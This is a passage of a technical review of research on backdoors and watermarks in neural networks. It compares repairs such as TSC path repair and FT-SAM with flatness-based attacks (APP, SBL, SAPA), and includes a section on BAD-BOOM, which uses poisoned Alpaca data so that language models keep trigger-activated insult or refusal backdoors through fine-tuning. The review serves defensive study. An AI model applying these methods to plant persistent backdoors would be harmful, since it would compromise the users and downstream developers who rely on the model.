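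Such copies exist because the order of the units in a hidden layer is arbitrary. Swapping two units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. For a network with weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_L$ and a reordering $P_l$ of each hidden layer, the new weights are

$$W_l'=P_l\,W_l\,P_{l-1}^{\top},$$

with no reordering of the inputs or the outputs. The copy has the same clean accuracy and the same backdoor as the original, but its units sit in different places.

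Each round of the repair, called Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity (TSC), runs as follows.

1. Reorder a copy of the model so that, on the clean images, each unit's activity matches as little as possible the unit in the same position of the original.
2. Train a Bézier curve between the original and this copy on clean data, and take the model at $t=0.4$. Its backdoor loss is high, but its clean loss has risen too.
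3. Reorder the units of that model to match the original as closely as possible, train a second curve from the original to it on clean data, and again take the model at $t=0.4$.

In supervised experiments, Peng and colleagues run three rounds, with a little fine-tuning between them. One round was usually not enough.

The first stage recreates the situation that Zhao and colleagues had with two independently trained models, without needing a second model. If the reordered weights are roughly uncorrelated with the originals, the two ends of the path are about $\sqrt2$ times the length of the weight vector apart, and the point at $t=0.4$ on the straight line lies more than half that vector's length from the backdoored model. This is a large distance compared with the small neighbourhoods of the current weights in which SAM seeks flatness. The second stage then realigns the units with those of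 the original model and recovers most of the clean accuracy.

Peng and colleagues support the design with a theorem comparing two curves whose bends have equal size in each layer. Under some smoothness conditions, the curve whose endpoints match less well has a higher upper bound on the loss along it. A higher bound allows a higher loss but doesn't guarantee one, so the theorem doesn't prove that reordering raises the backdoor loss, and most of the case for TSC is experimental. The theorem also applies to any data, including clean images, which is why the method needs a second stage.

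With 5% of the training data, TSC reduced ASR below the 15% threshold for a successful defence in every supervised test on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The threshold is generous, and the worst result, 14.48% on CIFAR-10, was only just below it. Clean accuracy usually fell by two to four points on CIFAR-10 and by four to nine on the ImageNet subset. On models without a backdoor, the repair lowered accuracy by 2.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 on the ImageNet subset, so a defender should expect a similar loss when a suspect model turns out to be clean.

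TSC needs labels only if the original training did, so Peng and colleagues also applied it to image encoders trained without class labels. For a backdoored CLIP model tested on the STL10 dataset with a classifier on top, ordinary path repair left the ASR at 99.86%, and TSC reduced it to 0.67%. But TSC sometimes severely reduced accuracy on other tasks, for example from 69.95% to 41.59% when the same model classified CIFAR-10 images by matching them to captions. Peng and colleagues attribute such losses to the repair data, captioned photographs that have little in common with small CIFAR-10 images.

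They also tested an attacker who knows the method. The attacker reorders a copy of the backdoored model, trains a curve between the two models on both clean and poisoned data while updating the ends, and releases one end. TSC still reduced the ASR to between 1.6% and 7.3% for eight attacks on CIFAR-10. In loss plots for one attack, the defender's curve, trained only on clean data, went through a different region from the attacker's, which may be why TSC still worked. Many reorderings satisfy step 1 about equally well, so the defender may not end up with the same reordered copy as the attacker. Like the earlier attacker, this one lowered the backdoor loss along one curve without flattening that loss around the released model.

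### Path-based repairs against flatness-trained and two-stage backdoors

However, Peng and colleagues tested TSC and ordinary path repair against two attacks that other researchers had designed with flatness in mind. These were Sequential Backdoor Learning (SBL), the two-stage method of Pham and colleagues, and SAPA, which uses a sharpness-aware objective to choose the poisoned images. For path repair, they used the single-model version, with a fine-tuned copy as the other endpoint of the path. The table shows the ASR on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned, both for these attacks and for the same two triggers with ordinary training.

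| Attack | No repair | Path repair | FT-SAM | TSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 88.74% | 7.62% | 3.50% | 1.90% |
| SBL with the BadNets trigger | 93.48% | 91.82% | 60.03% | 1.12% |
| Blend | 99.61% | 99.01% | 29.59% | 10.53% |
| SBL with the Blend trigger | 97.67% | 99.61% | 77.90% | 8.94% |
| SAPA | 100% | 100% | 8.40% | 4.51% |

In the first two rows, path repair removed the ordinary BadNets backdoor but had almost no effect on the same trigger after two-stage training. FT-SAM was also much less effective against the two-stage version. For Blend, path repair failed even against the ordinary backdoor, so its failure against the SBL version is not evidence about the effect of two-stage training. On GTSRB, path repair reduced the SBL backdoor with the BadNets trigger from 95.10% to 1.36%. This suggests that the protection depends heavily on the dataset and perhaps on how far fine-tuning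 moves the copy.

TSC brought the success rate of all three attacks below 10%, and SBL backdoors were no harder for it to remove than ordinary ones. A plausible reason is that a flat region protects a backdoor only while the weights stay inside it, and the first stage of TSC moves the weights much further than fine-tuning does. The experiment cannot confirm this because the tables list only one version of SBL for each trigger, so the effect of SBL's flat first stage can't be separated from that of its two-stage schedule.

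Path-Aware Minimization has not been tested against this kind of attack. Min and colleagues evaluated it on four backdoor attacks in which the attacker poisons the data but does not control training, and they left other kinds of attack to future work. They also did not include path repair among the methods they retuned. The ASRs for TSC were measured directly after the repair, so it remains unknown whether a few poisoned images would restore an SBL backdoor.

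## Training a backdoor or watermark to tolerate weight changes

The attackers who prepared for path repair kept the backdoor loss low along a single curve, but the defender found a different curve. An attacker could instead lower the backdoor loss everywhere near the released weights. The most thorough experiments with this idea come from people who want a durable backdoor for a legitimate reason, to prove that they own a model.

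### Backdoors as proof of ownership

A model's owner can plant a backdoor watermark by training the model to give a chosen label whenever an image carries a secret trigger. If the owner later suspects that someone else's web service runs a stolen copy, they can send it triggered images and measure how often it returns the chosen label. Papers on watermarks call this the watermark success rate, which is the same as the ASR. A thief trying to remove the watermark uses the same repairs as a defender trying to remove a malicious backdoor.

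An owner can accept a lower ASR than an attacker can. A trigger that works 25% of the time is a poor attack, but it is good evidence of theft if models without the watermark give the chosen label to only 5% of the same images.

### Training against the worst nearby weights

Gan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability*, first measured how small a weight change could remove an ordinary watermark from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They expressed each distance as a fraction of the length of the whole weight vector. Forty steps of fine-tuning moved the weights by 0.14 and left the ASR low. Moving the weights up the gradient of the backdoor loss brought the ASR close to zero within a distance of 0.03. Clean accuracy stayed high in both directions.

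Their remedy, adversarial parametric perturbation (APP), trains the watermark to work at the worst weights nearby:

$$\min_\theta\Big[L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)+\alpha\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon\lVert\theta\rVert}L_{\text{bd}}(\theta+\delta)\Big].$$

This resembles SAM, but it searches for the worst point using only the backdoor loss, so clean images cannot affect the perturbation as they can when an attacker runs SAM on a mixture of clean and backdoored images. The radius also scales with the size of the weights. Each training step works as follows.

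1. Compute the gradient of the clean loss on a batch of ordinary images.
2. Compute the gradient of the backdoor loss on a batch of triggered images, and move uphill along it by a distance $\epsilon\lVert\theta\rVert$.
3. Compute the gradient of the backdoor loss again at the perturbed weights and multiply it by $\alpha$.
4. Add the two gradients and apply the sum to the original weights.

On CIFAR-10 the radius $\epsilon$ was 0.02, one seventh of the distance that fine-tuning had moved the ordinary model. The backdoor can still be protected at that distance in flatter directions, because $\epsilon$ is the distance protected in the steepest direction. In the quadratic approximation, a displacement of length $7\epsilon$ raises the backdoor loss no more than the worst displacement of length $\epsilon$ if the curvature along it is less than 1/49 of the Hessian's largest eigenvalue.

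### Why clean images have to set the normalisation

APP failed when Gan and colleagues first tried it, for a reason that matters when testing any flatness-trained backdoor. Most image classifiers contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract each channel's mean and divide by its standard deviation. These layers calculate both statistics from the current batch during training and use running averages afterwards.

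In steps 2 and 3 of APP, the batch contains only triggered images, so the network normalises its inputs using the statistics of those images. A thief fine-tunes on clean images, whose statistics differed widely from those of triggered images in the layer that Gan and colleagues examined. APP therefore flattened the backdoor loss under a normalisation that the thief's copy would not use.

They therefore ran a clean batch through the network alongside the triggered batch and normalised the triggered images with the clean batch's statistics. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for a watermark made of the word "TEST" on the image.

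| Training on CIFAR-10 | Mean ASR after six removal methods | ASR after path repair |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary watermark | 40.4% | 16.6% |
| Clean normalisation only | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| APP only | 17.4% | 19.2% |
| APP with clean normalisation | 89.8% | 84.7% |

APP on its own did worse than no protection. The same weights compute different functions under different normalisation statistics, so a backdoor loss can be flat for one set of statistics and sharp for another. If training for flatness does not help a backdoor, experimenters should rule out this cause before drawing conclusions about flatness.

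### Watermark success after removal

The thief in these experiments has 10,000 images, a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training set and four times as many as a defender usually gets. Gan and colleagues tested three kinds of watermark image, each making up 1% of the training data: photographs with the word "TEST", photographs with random noise added, and house numbers from SVHN, which are unrelated to the ordinary task. They used fine-tuning, fine-pruning, ANP, NAD, path repair and neural network laundering, which reconstructs a likely trigger, resets the neurons that respond to it and fine-tunes the result. The table gives the ASR after each method except path repair.

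| Removal method | "TEST", ordinary | "TEST", APP | Noise, ordinary | Noise, APP | SVHN, ordinary | SVHN, APP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.56% | 99.87% | 99.99% | 100% | 100% | 99.95% |
| Fine-tuning | 56.78% | 96.63% | 28.38% | 66.54% | 18.82% | 96.15% |
| Fine-pruning | 74.58% | 98.44% | 28.21% | 75.59% | 24.61% | 95.46% |
| ANP | 25.34% | 99.56% | 14.52% | 83.73% | 22.31% | 99.60% |
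| NAD | 48.14% | 90.76% | 3.88% | 23.98% | 2.76% | 89.28% |
| Laundering | 21.02% | 68.58% | 1.00% | 3.22% | 67.35% | 94.49% |

APP helped in every case and lowered clean accuracy by less than half a point. As one would hope, it helped most against ANP, which picks the neurons to prune by a sensitivity close to the one that APP trains away. The noise watermark remained the weakest, and laundering removed it almost completely. According to Gan and colleagues, laundering failed on SVHN images because they have no added pattern to reconstruct.

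The fine-tuning here was fairly aggressive, with 30 passes and a starting learning rate of 0.05. Gan and colleagues note that many earlier claims of resistance to fine-tuning came from tests with small learning rates. When they retested the earlier watermark ROSE, its success rate fell from 97.5% to 77.5% at a learning rate of 0.001, 42.5% at 0.01 and 10% at 0.02. The APP watermark stayed above 99% at all three rates.

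Adversarial training that made the model resist small changes to its input images, without perturbing its weights, did not make the watermark more robust to weight changes. After fine-tuning, two versions of this training left attack success rates (ASRs) of 21% and 46%, compared with 57% for the ordinary watermark.

### The path-repair test

Gan and colleagues used the single-model version of path repair, fine-tuning the copy on half of the thief's data and training the curve on the other half. They kept the model at $t=0.9$, where clean accuracy was similar for all the watermarking methods. The table gives that model's ASR for every combination of dataset and watermark. Exponential weighting is an older method that makes the network rely on its largest weights. Noise training, a version of Bansal and colleagues' certified watermark, adds random Gaussian noise to the weights while the model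 learns the watermark.

| Dataset and watermark | Ordinary | Exponential weighting | Noise training | APP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, "TEST" | 16.56% | 25.17% | 29.97% | 84.65% |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 10.99% | 0.07% | 1.41% | 68.86% |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN images | 10.91% | 32.44% | 5.02% | 87.49% |
| CIFAR-100, "TEST" | 15.14% | 1.44% | 11.65% | 95.78% |
| CIFAR-100, noise | 52.77% | 8.75% | 38.44% | 93.82% |
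| CIFAR-100, unrelated images | 12.58% | 17.75% | 7.67% | 97.25% |
| ImageNet subset, "TEST" | 12.48% | 8.82% | 2.92% | 71.93% |
| ImageNet subset, noise | 8.06% | 4.19% | 3.41% | 28.40% |
| ImageNet subset, unrelated images | 54.43% | 12.94% | 65.74% | 93.97% |

The mean over the nine rows is 21.5% for the ordinary watermark and 80.2% for APP. In seven of the rows, path repair brought the ordinary watermark below 17%, so the repair was working and the difference reflects the training. Peng and colleagues' comparisons for SAPA and the Blend version of SBL are less clear, because path repair also failed against the ordinary backdoor. Gan and colleagues found the same ranking at points on the curve other than $t=0.9$, and when they changed the target label on CIFAR-10. Over five labels, path repair left between 73% and 90% of the APP watermark's success, and between 7% and 17% of the ordinary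 one's.

Noise training did badly. It smooths the backdoor loss over random directions, whereas APP smooths it in the steepest direction it can find. The two kinds of smoothing differ greatly in a large network, as in the two-weight example with a million flat weights added. The comparison does not prove that direction caused the poor result, because the amount of noise may have been wrong for this network.

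Varying the radius gives better evidence that the width of the flat region matters. The table shows results for the "TEST" watermark on CIFAR-10. The row with radius 0 is for the model with clean normalisation and no perturbation.

| Radius $\epsilon$ | Clean accuracy before removal | ASR, fine-tuning | ASR, NAD | ASR, path repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.94% | 58.14% | 35.17% | 19.14% |
| 0.005 | 93.50% | 88.93% | 61.94% | 39.04% |
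| 0.01 | 93.62% | 95.57% | 63.40% | 59.85% |
| 0.02 | 93.42% | 96.63% | 90.76% | 84.65% |
| 0.04 | 93.34% | 95.88% | 81.50% | 89.94% |

A radius of 0.005 was nearly enough to protect the watermark against fine-tuning, but path repair could still remove most of it. Protection against path repair kept improving up to the largest radius tested. This would be expected if path repair moves the weights further than fine-tuning does, or in a worse direction, so that the flat region has to be wider to contain the shift. Clean accuracy hardly changed over this range of radii.

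APP lowered clean accuracy more on the ImageNet subset, which has 100 classes. The model with the "TEST" watermark started at a clean accuracy of 72.29% with APP, against 74.81% with the ordinary watermark, and fine-pruning still reduced the APP watermark's ASR to 21.46%. The paper gives the radius for this experiment as 0.01 in its main text and 0.001 in its appendix, so it is hard to tell how much protection these models had to begin with. Watermarks also survived less well on MobileNetV2, a smaller network, where path repair left an ASR of 48.73% with APP and 23.09% with the ordinary watermark.

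Flatness is the natural explanation for these results, though Gan and colleagues support it only with plots. The plots show that the ASR stays high over a larger area around the APP model, along both the fine-tuning direction and the backdoor gradient. Gan and colleagues don't report the Hessian or how far the removal methods moved the weights, so part of the effect could come from repairs that moved the APP models less.

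The path-repair test also covers only the easier case for the owner. Fine-tuning alone left the APP watermark at about 96%, so the fine-tuned copy at the far end of the curve almost certainly still carried it. A curve to an independently trained model, or to a reordered copy as in TSC, would leave the neighbourhood that APP protects. Gan and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a limit on how far the thief moves the weights, that a real thief only has to preserve clean accuracy, and that nobody has a usable formula for how far he can move the weights while doing so.

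### Watermarking a model with one unrelated photograph

A marketplace that sells models uploaded by its users, for example, may need to watermark a finished model without access to its training data. In *Safe and Robust Watermark Injection with a Single OoD Image*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2023) do this with a single photograph, such as one of a busy city street. (OoD means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data.) They crop, rotate and recolour pieces of the photograph to make a dataset, add a trigger to a tenth of the pieces, and fine-tune the model on the dataset for 20 passes. The model learns to repeat its earlier predictions on pieces without the trigger, which preserves its ordinary behaviour, and to predict the chosen label on pieces with the trigger.

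During the first few passes, training also searches for the worst nearby weights, within a radius set separately for each layer. On CIFAR-10, the radius is 10% of the norm of that layer's weights. Unlike APP's search, this one raises the whole training loss, including the part that preserves ordinary behaviour, plus a penalty for giving different predictions on plain and triggered pieces. Training therefore flattens a mixture of losses, not just the backdoor loss.

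The hardest test in the paper replaces the last layer's weights with random ones and then fine-tunes every layer on 10% of the CIFAR-10 training data. All the watermarks had an ASR of at least 94% before the test. The table gives the ASR afterwards for two triggers.

| Watermark training | ASR, full-image Trojan pattern | ASR, 8 by 8 Trojan square |
|---|---|---|
| Real CIFAR-10 images | 4.13% | 3.42% |
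| Pieces of one photograph | 19.94% | 12.81% |
| Pieces of one photograph, with weight perturbation | 57.52% | 24.19% |

(The watermark trained on CIFAR-10 images uses triggered CIFAR-10 images for this measurement, and the other two use triggered pieces of the photograph.)

The perturbation accounts for most of the gain on the Trojan pattern and about half of it on the square. The rest comes from the choice of images, without any flattening. Yu and colleagues argue that clean fine-tuning affects the model's behaviour on images like the thief's more than on street fragments. In terms of the expansion, the backdoor loss on street fragments may have little slope or curvature along the displacement that the thief's data produce.

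Their traffic-sign results support this for one trigger and contradict it for another. After fine-tuning every layer of a model with a smooth trigger, the ASR was 67.72% on pieces of the photograph, while on traffic signs it had fallen from 13.29% to 0.51%. With the Trojan pattern, the ASR fell from 75.13% to 17.26% on the pieces but only from 74.35% to 32.57% on the signs. This trick is more useful to an owner, who can choose the test images, than to an attacker, who usually needs the trigger to work on the inputs that the victim's model receives.

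Yu and colleagues also suggest that the perturbation works by moving the weights further from the clean model. Without it, fine-tuning leaves the weight distribution almost identical to the clean model's, and they expect such small changes to be easy to undo. With it, the weights shift visibly. This experiment cannot show whether the perturbation helps because the watermarked model is far from the clean one or because it lies in a flat region.

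The paper also reports a case where the watermark survives and flatness cannot be the cause. A thief who can only query the model trains a new network on its outputs. The new network starts from its own weights, so a flat region around the original's weights cannot protect the watermark. The ASR on CIFAR-10 was still 95.47% for the Trojan pattern and 90.51% for the square. Yu and colleagues suspect that the original model's output probabilities carry the watermark into the copy.

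### Too much noise in image generators

APP's success rose with its radius and then levelled off, but *Wide Flat Minimum Watermarking for Robust Ownership Verification of GANs* (Fei, Xia and colleagues, 2023) found a sharp fall at larger radii. A GAN (generative adversarial network) trains an image generator to fool a second network that tries to tell real images from generated ones. The watermark is a string of 100 bits that a separate decoder network can read from any image the generator produces. It has no trigger, so it is not a backdoor, but the owner likewise wants its loss to stay low when a thief fine-tunes the generator on its ordinary objective.

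At each training step, Fei and colleagues make several copies of the generator and add to every weight a random number between $-b$ and $b$. They average the gradients of the watermark loss over the copies and apply the average to the original weights, together with the ordinary gradient. To second order, noise of this kind adds

$$\frac{b^2}{6}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

to the loss, where $H$ is the Hessian of the watermark loss, because a uniform number between $-b$ and $b$ has variance $b^2/3$. Training therefore presses down on the total curvature, and a tenfold larger $b$ presses a hundred times as hard.

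They varied $b$ for StyleGAN2, a generator of face images, using four noisy copies per step. Two unrelated 100-bit strings agree on about 50 bits, and a verifier who tolerates a false accusation rate of one in a thousand requires 65 matches. The generator without a watermark had an FID, a standard measure of image quality, of 5.28 (lower is better).

| Noise range $b$ | Correct bits before fine-tuning | Correct bits after fine-tuning | FID before fine-tuning |
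|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 64.6% | 5.28 |
| 0.3 | 99.9% | 73.3% | 5.48 |
| 1.0 | 99.9% | 80.4% | 5.36 |
| 3.0 | 97.1% | 72.4% | 5.51 |
| 5.0 | 95.7% | 61.5% | 8.10 |
| 10.0 | 94.5% | 58.1% | 11.60 |

After fine-tuning, the average image fell just short of the threshold at the smallest range, $b=0.1$, passed comfortably at $b=1.0$, and failed by a wider margin at $b=10$. Using more noisy copies helped little. At $b=1.0$, four copies gave 80.4% and sixteen gave 81.4%.

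Fei and colleagues give two reasons for the fall. A very large $b$ lowers the number of correct bits even before any attack. It also greatly changes the distribution of the generator's weights, which makes the gradients of the ordinary loss larger. Fine-tuning then moves the weights out of the flat region faster.

Going from a range of 1.0 to 10 lowers accuracy by 5 points before fine-tuning and by 22 points after it, so the loss before the attack can explain only part of the fall. The argument about gradients implies that the owner's training changes the thief's displacement as well as the curvature. If a wider range cut the curvature along the displacement to a quarter but doubled the displacement's length, the quadratic term $\tfrac12\kappa r^2$ would not change. If the length more than doubled, the watermark would do worse even though the region was flatter.

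Fei and colleagues show that the weight distribution shifts more for a large $b$, but they do not report the size of the gradients or the length of the displacement, so this remains a hypothesis. The region may also have stopped getting wider. They say that a minimum that tolerates very large noise and keeps good image quality may not exist. Plotting the watermark loss against the distance moved, for each value of $b$, would distinguish the two explanations.

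Fine-tuning works against this kind of watermark more directly than against a backdoor, because every image the thief trains on lacks the hidden bits, while a backdoor's trigger never appears in the clean data. Even so, Fei and colleagues' StyleGAN2 watermark kept more than 80% of its bits after about 5,000 steps, whereas about 100 steps were enough to remove the two earlier watermarks they compared it with. On two networks that sharpen or denoise images, the best watermark kept about 70% of its bits after fine-tuning.

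They write that the watermark should survive as long as the change in the weights is smaller than $b$. Random noise cannot support this guarantee, because it almost never points in the steepest direction. Adding uniform noise between $-1$ and 1 to ten million weights moves them a distance of about 1,800. Fine-tuning probably moves them much less, yet it still erased a fifth of the bits.

### Backdoors in language models

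Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Broadening the Backdoor Basin*, apply the same idea to attacks on language models. People who download such a model often fine-tune it on their own examples, which removes many backdoors. To find out why, the researchers moved the weights of backdoored models along two perpendicular directions and measured the objective that the attacker had minimised. They found that conventional poisoning had left the models in narrow, sharp basins, and concluded that even a modest drift in the weights during fine-tuning moves a model out of the region where the backdoor works.

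*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) independently supports the finding that fine-tuning makes models forget backdoors, but gives less support for a total collapse. Representative attacks in its experiments lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness after several rounds of fine-tuning. The evidence for the narrow basin comes from two-dimensional plots. Such plots cover only a few directions out of a billion, so they cannot show how wide the region is in the others, and their results depend on whether one of the two directions resembles the weight change from real fine-tuning.

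Zhao, Xie and colleagues argue that SAM, the obvious way to widen the basin, suits language models poorly because it treats all weights alike, while a backdoor usually depends on a small, highly sensitive subset. In a model with a billion parameters, little of SAM's perturbation reaches that subset.

SAM's perturbation follows the gradient, so it moves sensitive weights further. But its total length is fixed, and a huge number of slightly sensitive weights can together take up most of it. Suppose that 100 weights matter to the backdoor and each has a gradient of 1, while a million others each have a gradient of 0.1. The million have a hundred times the combined squared gradient, so the 100 receive only about 1% of the perturbation's squared length.

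BAD-BOOM, the attack that Zhao, Xie and colleagues propose, changes the shape of the neighbourhood in which training looks for the worst point. SAM searches a ball, which has the same radius in every direction. BAD-BOOM searches an ellipsoid that extends further along the weights to which the backdoor is most sensitive, and it uses Fisher information to measure that sensitivity. In simplified form, with $F_i$ for the Fisher information of weight $i$, the constraint and the steepest step under it are

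$$\sum_i\frac{\delta_i^2}{F_i}\le\rho^2,\qquad \delta_i\propto F_i\,g_i .$$

A weight with a large $F_i$ can change a lot within the budget. In the example, with $F_i$ set to the squared gradient, the 100 sensitive weights now receive 99% of the squared length. Training therefore has to make the backdoor work even when only those weights change a lot.

NGF and FIP use Fisher information in the opposite way, to hold weights in place.

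Zhao, Xie and colleagues planted backdoors in three small open models, Qwen3 with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. They did this by poisoning Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions and answers. They tried three triggers: a fixed phrase, a single keyword, and a topic of conversation. For each, the model had to produce either an insult or a refusal. They then fine-tuned each backdoored model on trigger-free data for one of three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, solving school mathematics problems, or following instructions. The baselines were the same attack trained with AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, and with SAM.

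*Broadening the Backdoor Basin* reports that BAD-BOOM kept a high ASR across these models, triggers and tasks, with competitive performance on ordinary inputs. The comparison with SAM is the most relevant to the argument, because both methods flatten the loss and differ only in the shape of the neighbourhood. Beating AdamW but not SAM would show that flattening helps, but not that Fisher weighting does.

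Fine-tuning on sentiment or mathematics changes the weights those tasks depend on, which may overlap little with the weights that carry the backdoor. A wider basin along the backdoor's sensitive weights helps only to the extent that fine-tuning moves those weights. Of the three tasks, instruction following is the hardest test of the backdoor, because the poisoned data were also instructions and clean examples of the same kind counteract the planted response more directly.

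Experiments on models of this size also leave open the more important case of larger models. Chen and colleagues found that larger language models tolerate random weight changes better, although the loss still rises sharply in the worst directions. According to *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), Hubinger and colleagues found backdoors most persistent in the largest models they tested. Ordinary backdoors in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters might therefore not sit in narrow basins, in which case an attacker would gain less from a method that widens them.

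The tests cover single downstream tasks, not the long series of updates a deployed model may go through. A flat region lets the weights move farther before the backdoor fails, but enough fine-tuning can still move them out of it. A defender who suspects a backdoor can also choose a higher learning rate or a repair such as FT-SAM, which an ordinary user adapting a model would not do. Zhao, Xie and colleagues conclude only that clean fine-tuning alone may not be enough to remove a backdoor when the attacker has planned for it.

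### When the attacker controls only the data

All the methods so far let the owner or attacker run the training. Sharpness-aware data poisoning, which He, Xu and colleagues proposed in 2023, is for an attacker who can only slip poisoned examples into data that someone else will train on. He never touches the final weights and does not know the victim's random starting point, so he trains a stand-in model of his own and adjusts the poisoned examples until their effect holds across the stand-in's neighbourhood. For a backdoor, the objective has the form

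$$\min_{D_p}\;\max_{\lVert v\rVert\le\rho}\;L_{\text{bd}}\big(\theta(D_p)+v\big),$$

where $D_p$ is the set of poisoned examples and $\theta(D_p)$ are the weights that result from training the stand-in on the clean data and $D_p$ together.

The perturbation $v$ resembles the one in APP, where it represents a repair to the model that the owner released. Here it represents the difference between the attacker's stand-in model and the model the victim trains from scratch. The attacker wants a backdoor that survives retraining, and surviving a later repair would be a bonus.

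A small radius is unlikely to cover that difference, since separately trained networks usually end up with weights that are far apart. If the method transfers, this is probably because examples whose effect does not depend on the fine details of the stand-in's weights also work on other networks.

The victim's model may not be flat either, because the victim trains with his own optimiser and nothing in that training selects for weights around which the backdoor loss stays low. This method, SAPA, survived path repair but not FT-SAM in Peng and colleagues' tests. Those tests did not include the same trigger without the sharpness-aware step, so the survival under path repair could have come from either the trigger or the sharpness objective.

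## Training a backdoor in two stages, with and without flatness

APP and BAD-BOOM protect a backdoor by widening the region of weights in which it works. An attacker who runs the training can also prepare for the repair. If he expects the defender to fine-tune on clean data, he can do some clean fine-tuning first and release a model whose backdoor survived it. Sequential Backdoor Learning (SBL), which Pham and colleagues presented at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2024, combines this clean fine-tuning with SAM. They also tested each method without the other, so their results give some idea of how much of the durability comes from flatness.

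### The two stages

SBL borrows from continual learning, the study of how a network can learn one task after another without forgetting the earlier ones. The backdoor is the first task, and the defender's clean fine-tuning is a later one. The attacker tries to prevent the catastrophic forgetting that the defender relies on to remove the backdoor.

In the experiments, 85% of the training images form a mixed set of clean and poisoned examples, 10% form a clean set, and the remaining 5% go to the defender. Training has two stages.

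1. Train on the mixed set with SAM. Call the resulting weights $\theta_1$.
2. Continue from $\theta_1$ on the clean set alone, at a tenth of the learning rate (0.001 instead of 0.01), and minimise

$$L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)+R(\theta_1,\theta),$$

where $R$ is a term that limits forgetting. The result, $\theta_2$, is the model that the attacker releases, and the defender's fine-tuning turns it into $\theta_3$.

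The second stage is itself a weak fine-tuning repair. On CIFAR-10 it makes 100 passes over 5,000 clean images, while the defender makes 50 passes over 2,500 images at five or ten times the attacker's learning rate. Both use clean images from the same dataset, so the second stage closely resembles the real repair. Pham and colleagues mention users who adapt a downloaded model to their own problem, but they did not test fine-tuning on a different task.

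The baseline is an ordinary backdoored model trained on the mixed and clean sets together, in one stage and without SAM. It trains on the same images as the SBL model, so any difference in durability comes from SAM, the order of training or the term $R$.

### Terms that limit forgetting

The simplest version of the second stage, which Pham and colleagues call naive, has no $R$ and relies on the low learning rate. They also tried three standard ways of limiting forgetting.

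Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) makes it expensive to change weights that mattered to the first task:

$$R=\sum_j F_j\,(\theta_j-\theta_{1,j})^2 ,$$

where $F_j$ is the Fisher information of weight $j$. NGF and FIP use the same penalty with Fisher information from clean images. In SBL, the attacker measures it on the mixed set, so the penalty covers the trigger response too. How much it covers is uncertain, because Fisher information comes from gradients, and a model that is nearly certain about its triggered images has almost no gradient on them. The penalty may need a large multiplier to have any effect, and the printed formula has none.

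Logit anchoring keeps the model's class scores (logits) on clean images close to those of $\theta_1$, and it uses no triggered images. The formula in the appendix sums the raw score differences, so a rise in one class would cancel a fall in another. Pham and colleagues presumably squared the differences.

Averaged gradient episodic memory (A-GEM) stores 512 images from the mixed set. At each step it computes the gradient $g$ on a clean batch and a reference gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$ on 128 of the stored images. If $g\cdot g_{\text{ref}}$ is negative, a step that helps the clean batch would harm the stored images, and A-GEM removes the harmful part:

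$$\tilde g=g-\frac{g\cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{g_{\text{ref}}\cdot g_{\text{ref}}}\,g_{\text{ref}} .$$

With $g=(3,-1)$ and $g_{\text{ref}}=(0,1)$, the corrected gradient is $(3,0)$. A step along it leaves the loss on the stored images unchanged to first order. A-GEM is the only option that runs triggered images through the network during the second stage. If the 512 stored images have the same mixture as the set they come from, 50 to 60 of them carry the trigger.

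All three constraints apply only while the attacker is training. EWC, for example, can converge to weights where the penalty's gradient cancels a nonzero clean gradient. The defender fine-tunes without the penalty, so the weights can move again. A forgetting term can therefore help the backdoor survive only by leaving the model at a better starting point.

### Attack success after fine-tuning

The table shows results for ResNet-18 after the defender fine-tunes it at a learning rate of 0.01. ImageNet-10 has about 10,000 training photographs in ten classes, which Pham and colleagues shrank to 64 by 64 pixels.

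| Dataset and trigger | Clean accuracy, conventional | ASR, conventional | Clean accuracy, SBL with EWC | ASR, SBL with EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 88.68% | 1.79% | 91.68% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, Blend | 89.79% | 8.48% | 91.56% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, SIG | 89.59% | 0.38% | 91.69% | 97.96% |
| CIFAR-10, Dynamic | 89.91% | 6.93% | 91.24% | 99.94% |
| GTSRB, BadNets | 97.21% | 3.09% | 98.04% | 100% |
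| ImageNet-10, BadNets | 51.38% | 10.47% | 85.19% | 76.54% |
| ImageNet-10, Blend | 59.00% | 6.88% | 81.88% | 74.06% |
| ImageNet-10, SIG | 55.50% | 7.82% | 83.00% | 76.79% |

On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, NAD and FT-SAM did no better than plain fine-tuning against SBL. The lowest ASR after any of the four repairs was 95.98%, for the SIG trigger without a forgetting term. The choice of forgetting term made almost no difference on these two datasets, because ASR was close to 100% even for the naive version.

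ImageNet-10 is the harder case for the attacker and also the more interesting one. The repairs reduced the SBL backdoors there, but only in part. FT-SAM did best against Blend, leaving an ASR of 36.41% for the naive version, 46.79% with EWC and 62.95% with A-GEM. The forgetting terms therefore help where there is room to see it. (The appendix gives exactly the same clean accuracy and ASR for anchoring as for EWC in this test, which looks like a copying slip.)

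The conventional ImageNet-10 models are a poor baseline because the repairs badly reduced their clean accuracy. Fine-tuning on about 500 images cut the BadNets model's clean accuracy from 89.65% to 51.38%. Even without a backdoor, a model that misclassifies half its images, with the errors spread evenly, would give the target label to about 5% of images from other classes, so an ASR of 10% is weak evidence of a backdoor. The comparison is fairer at similar clean accuracy. Fine-tuning at the lower learning rate of 0.005 left the conventional model with 73.27% clean accuracy and an ASR of 6.71%, while NAD left the SBL model with 73.69% clean accuracy and an ASR of 74.03%. The difference in durability is therefore not just a result of the conventional model's lost accuracy.

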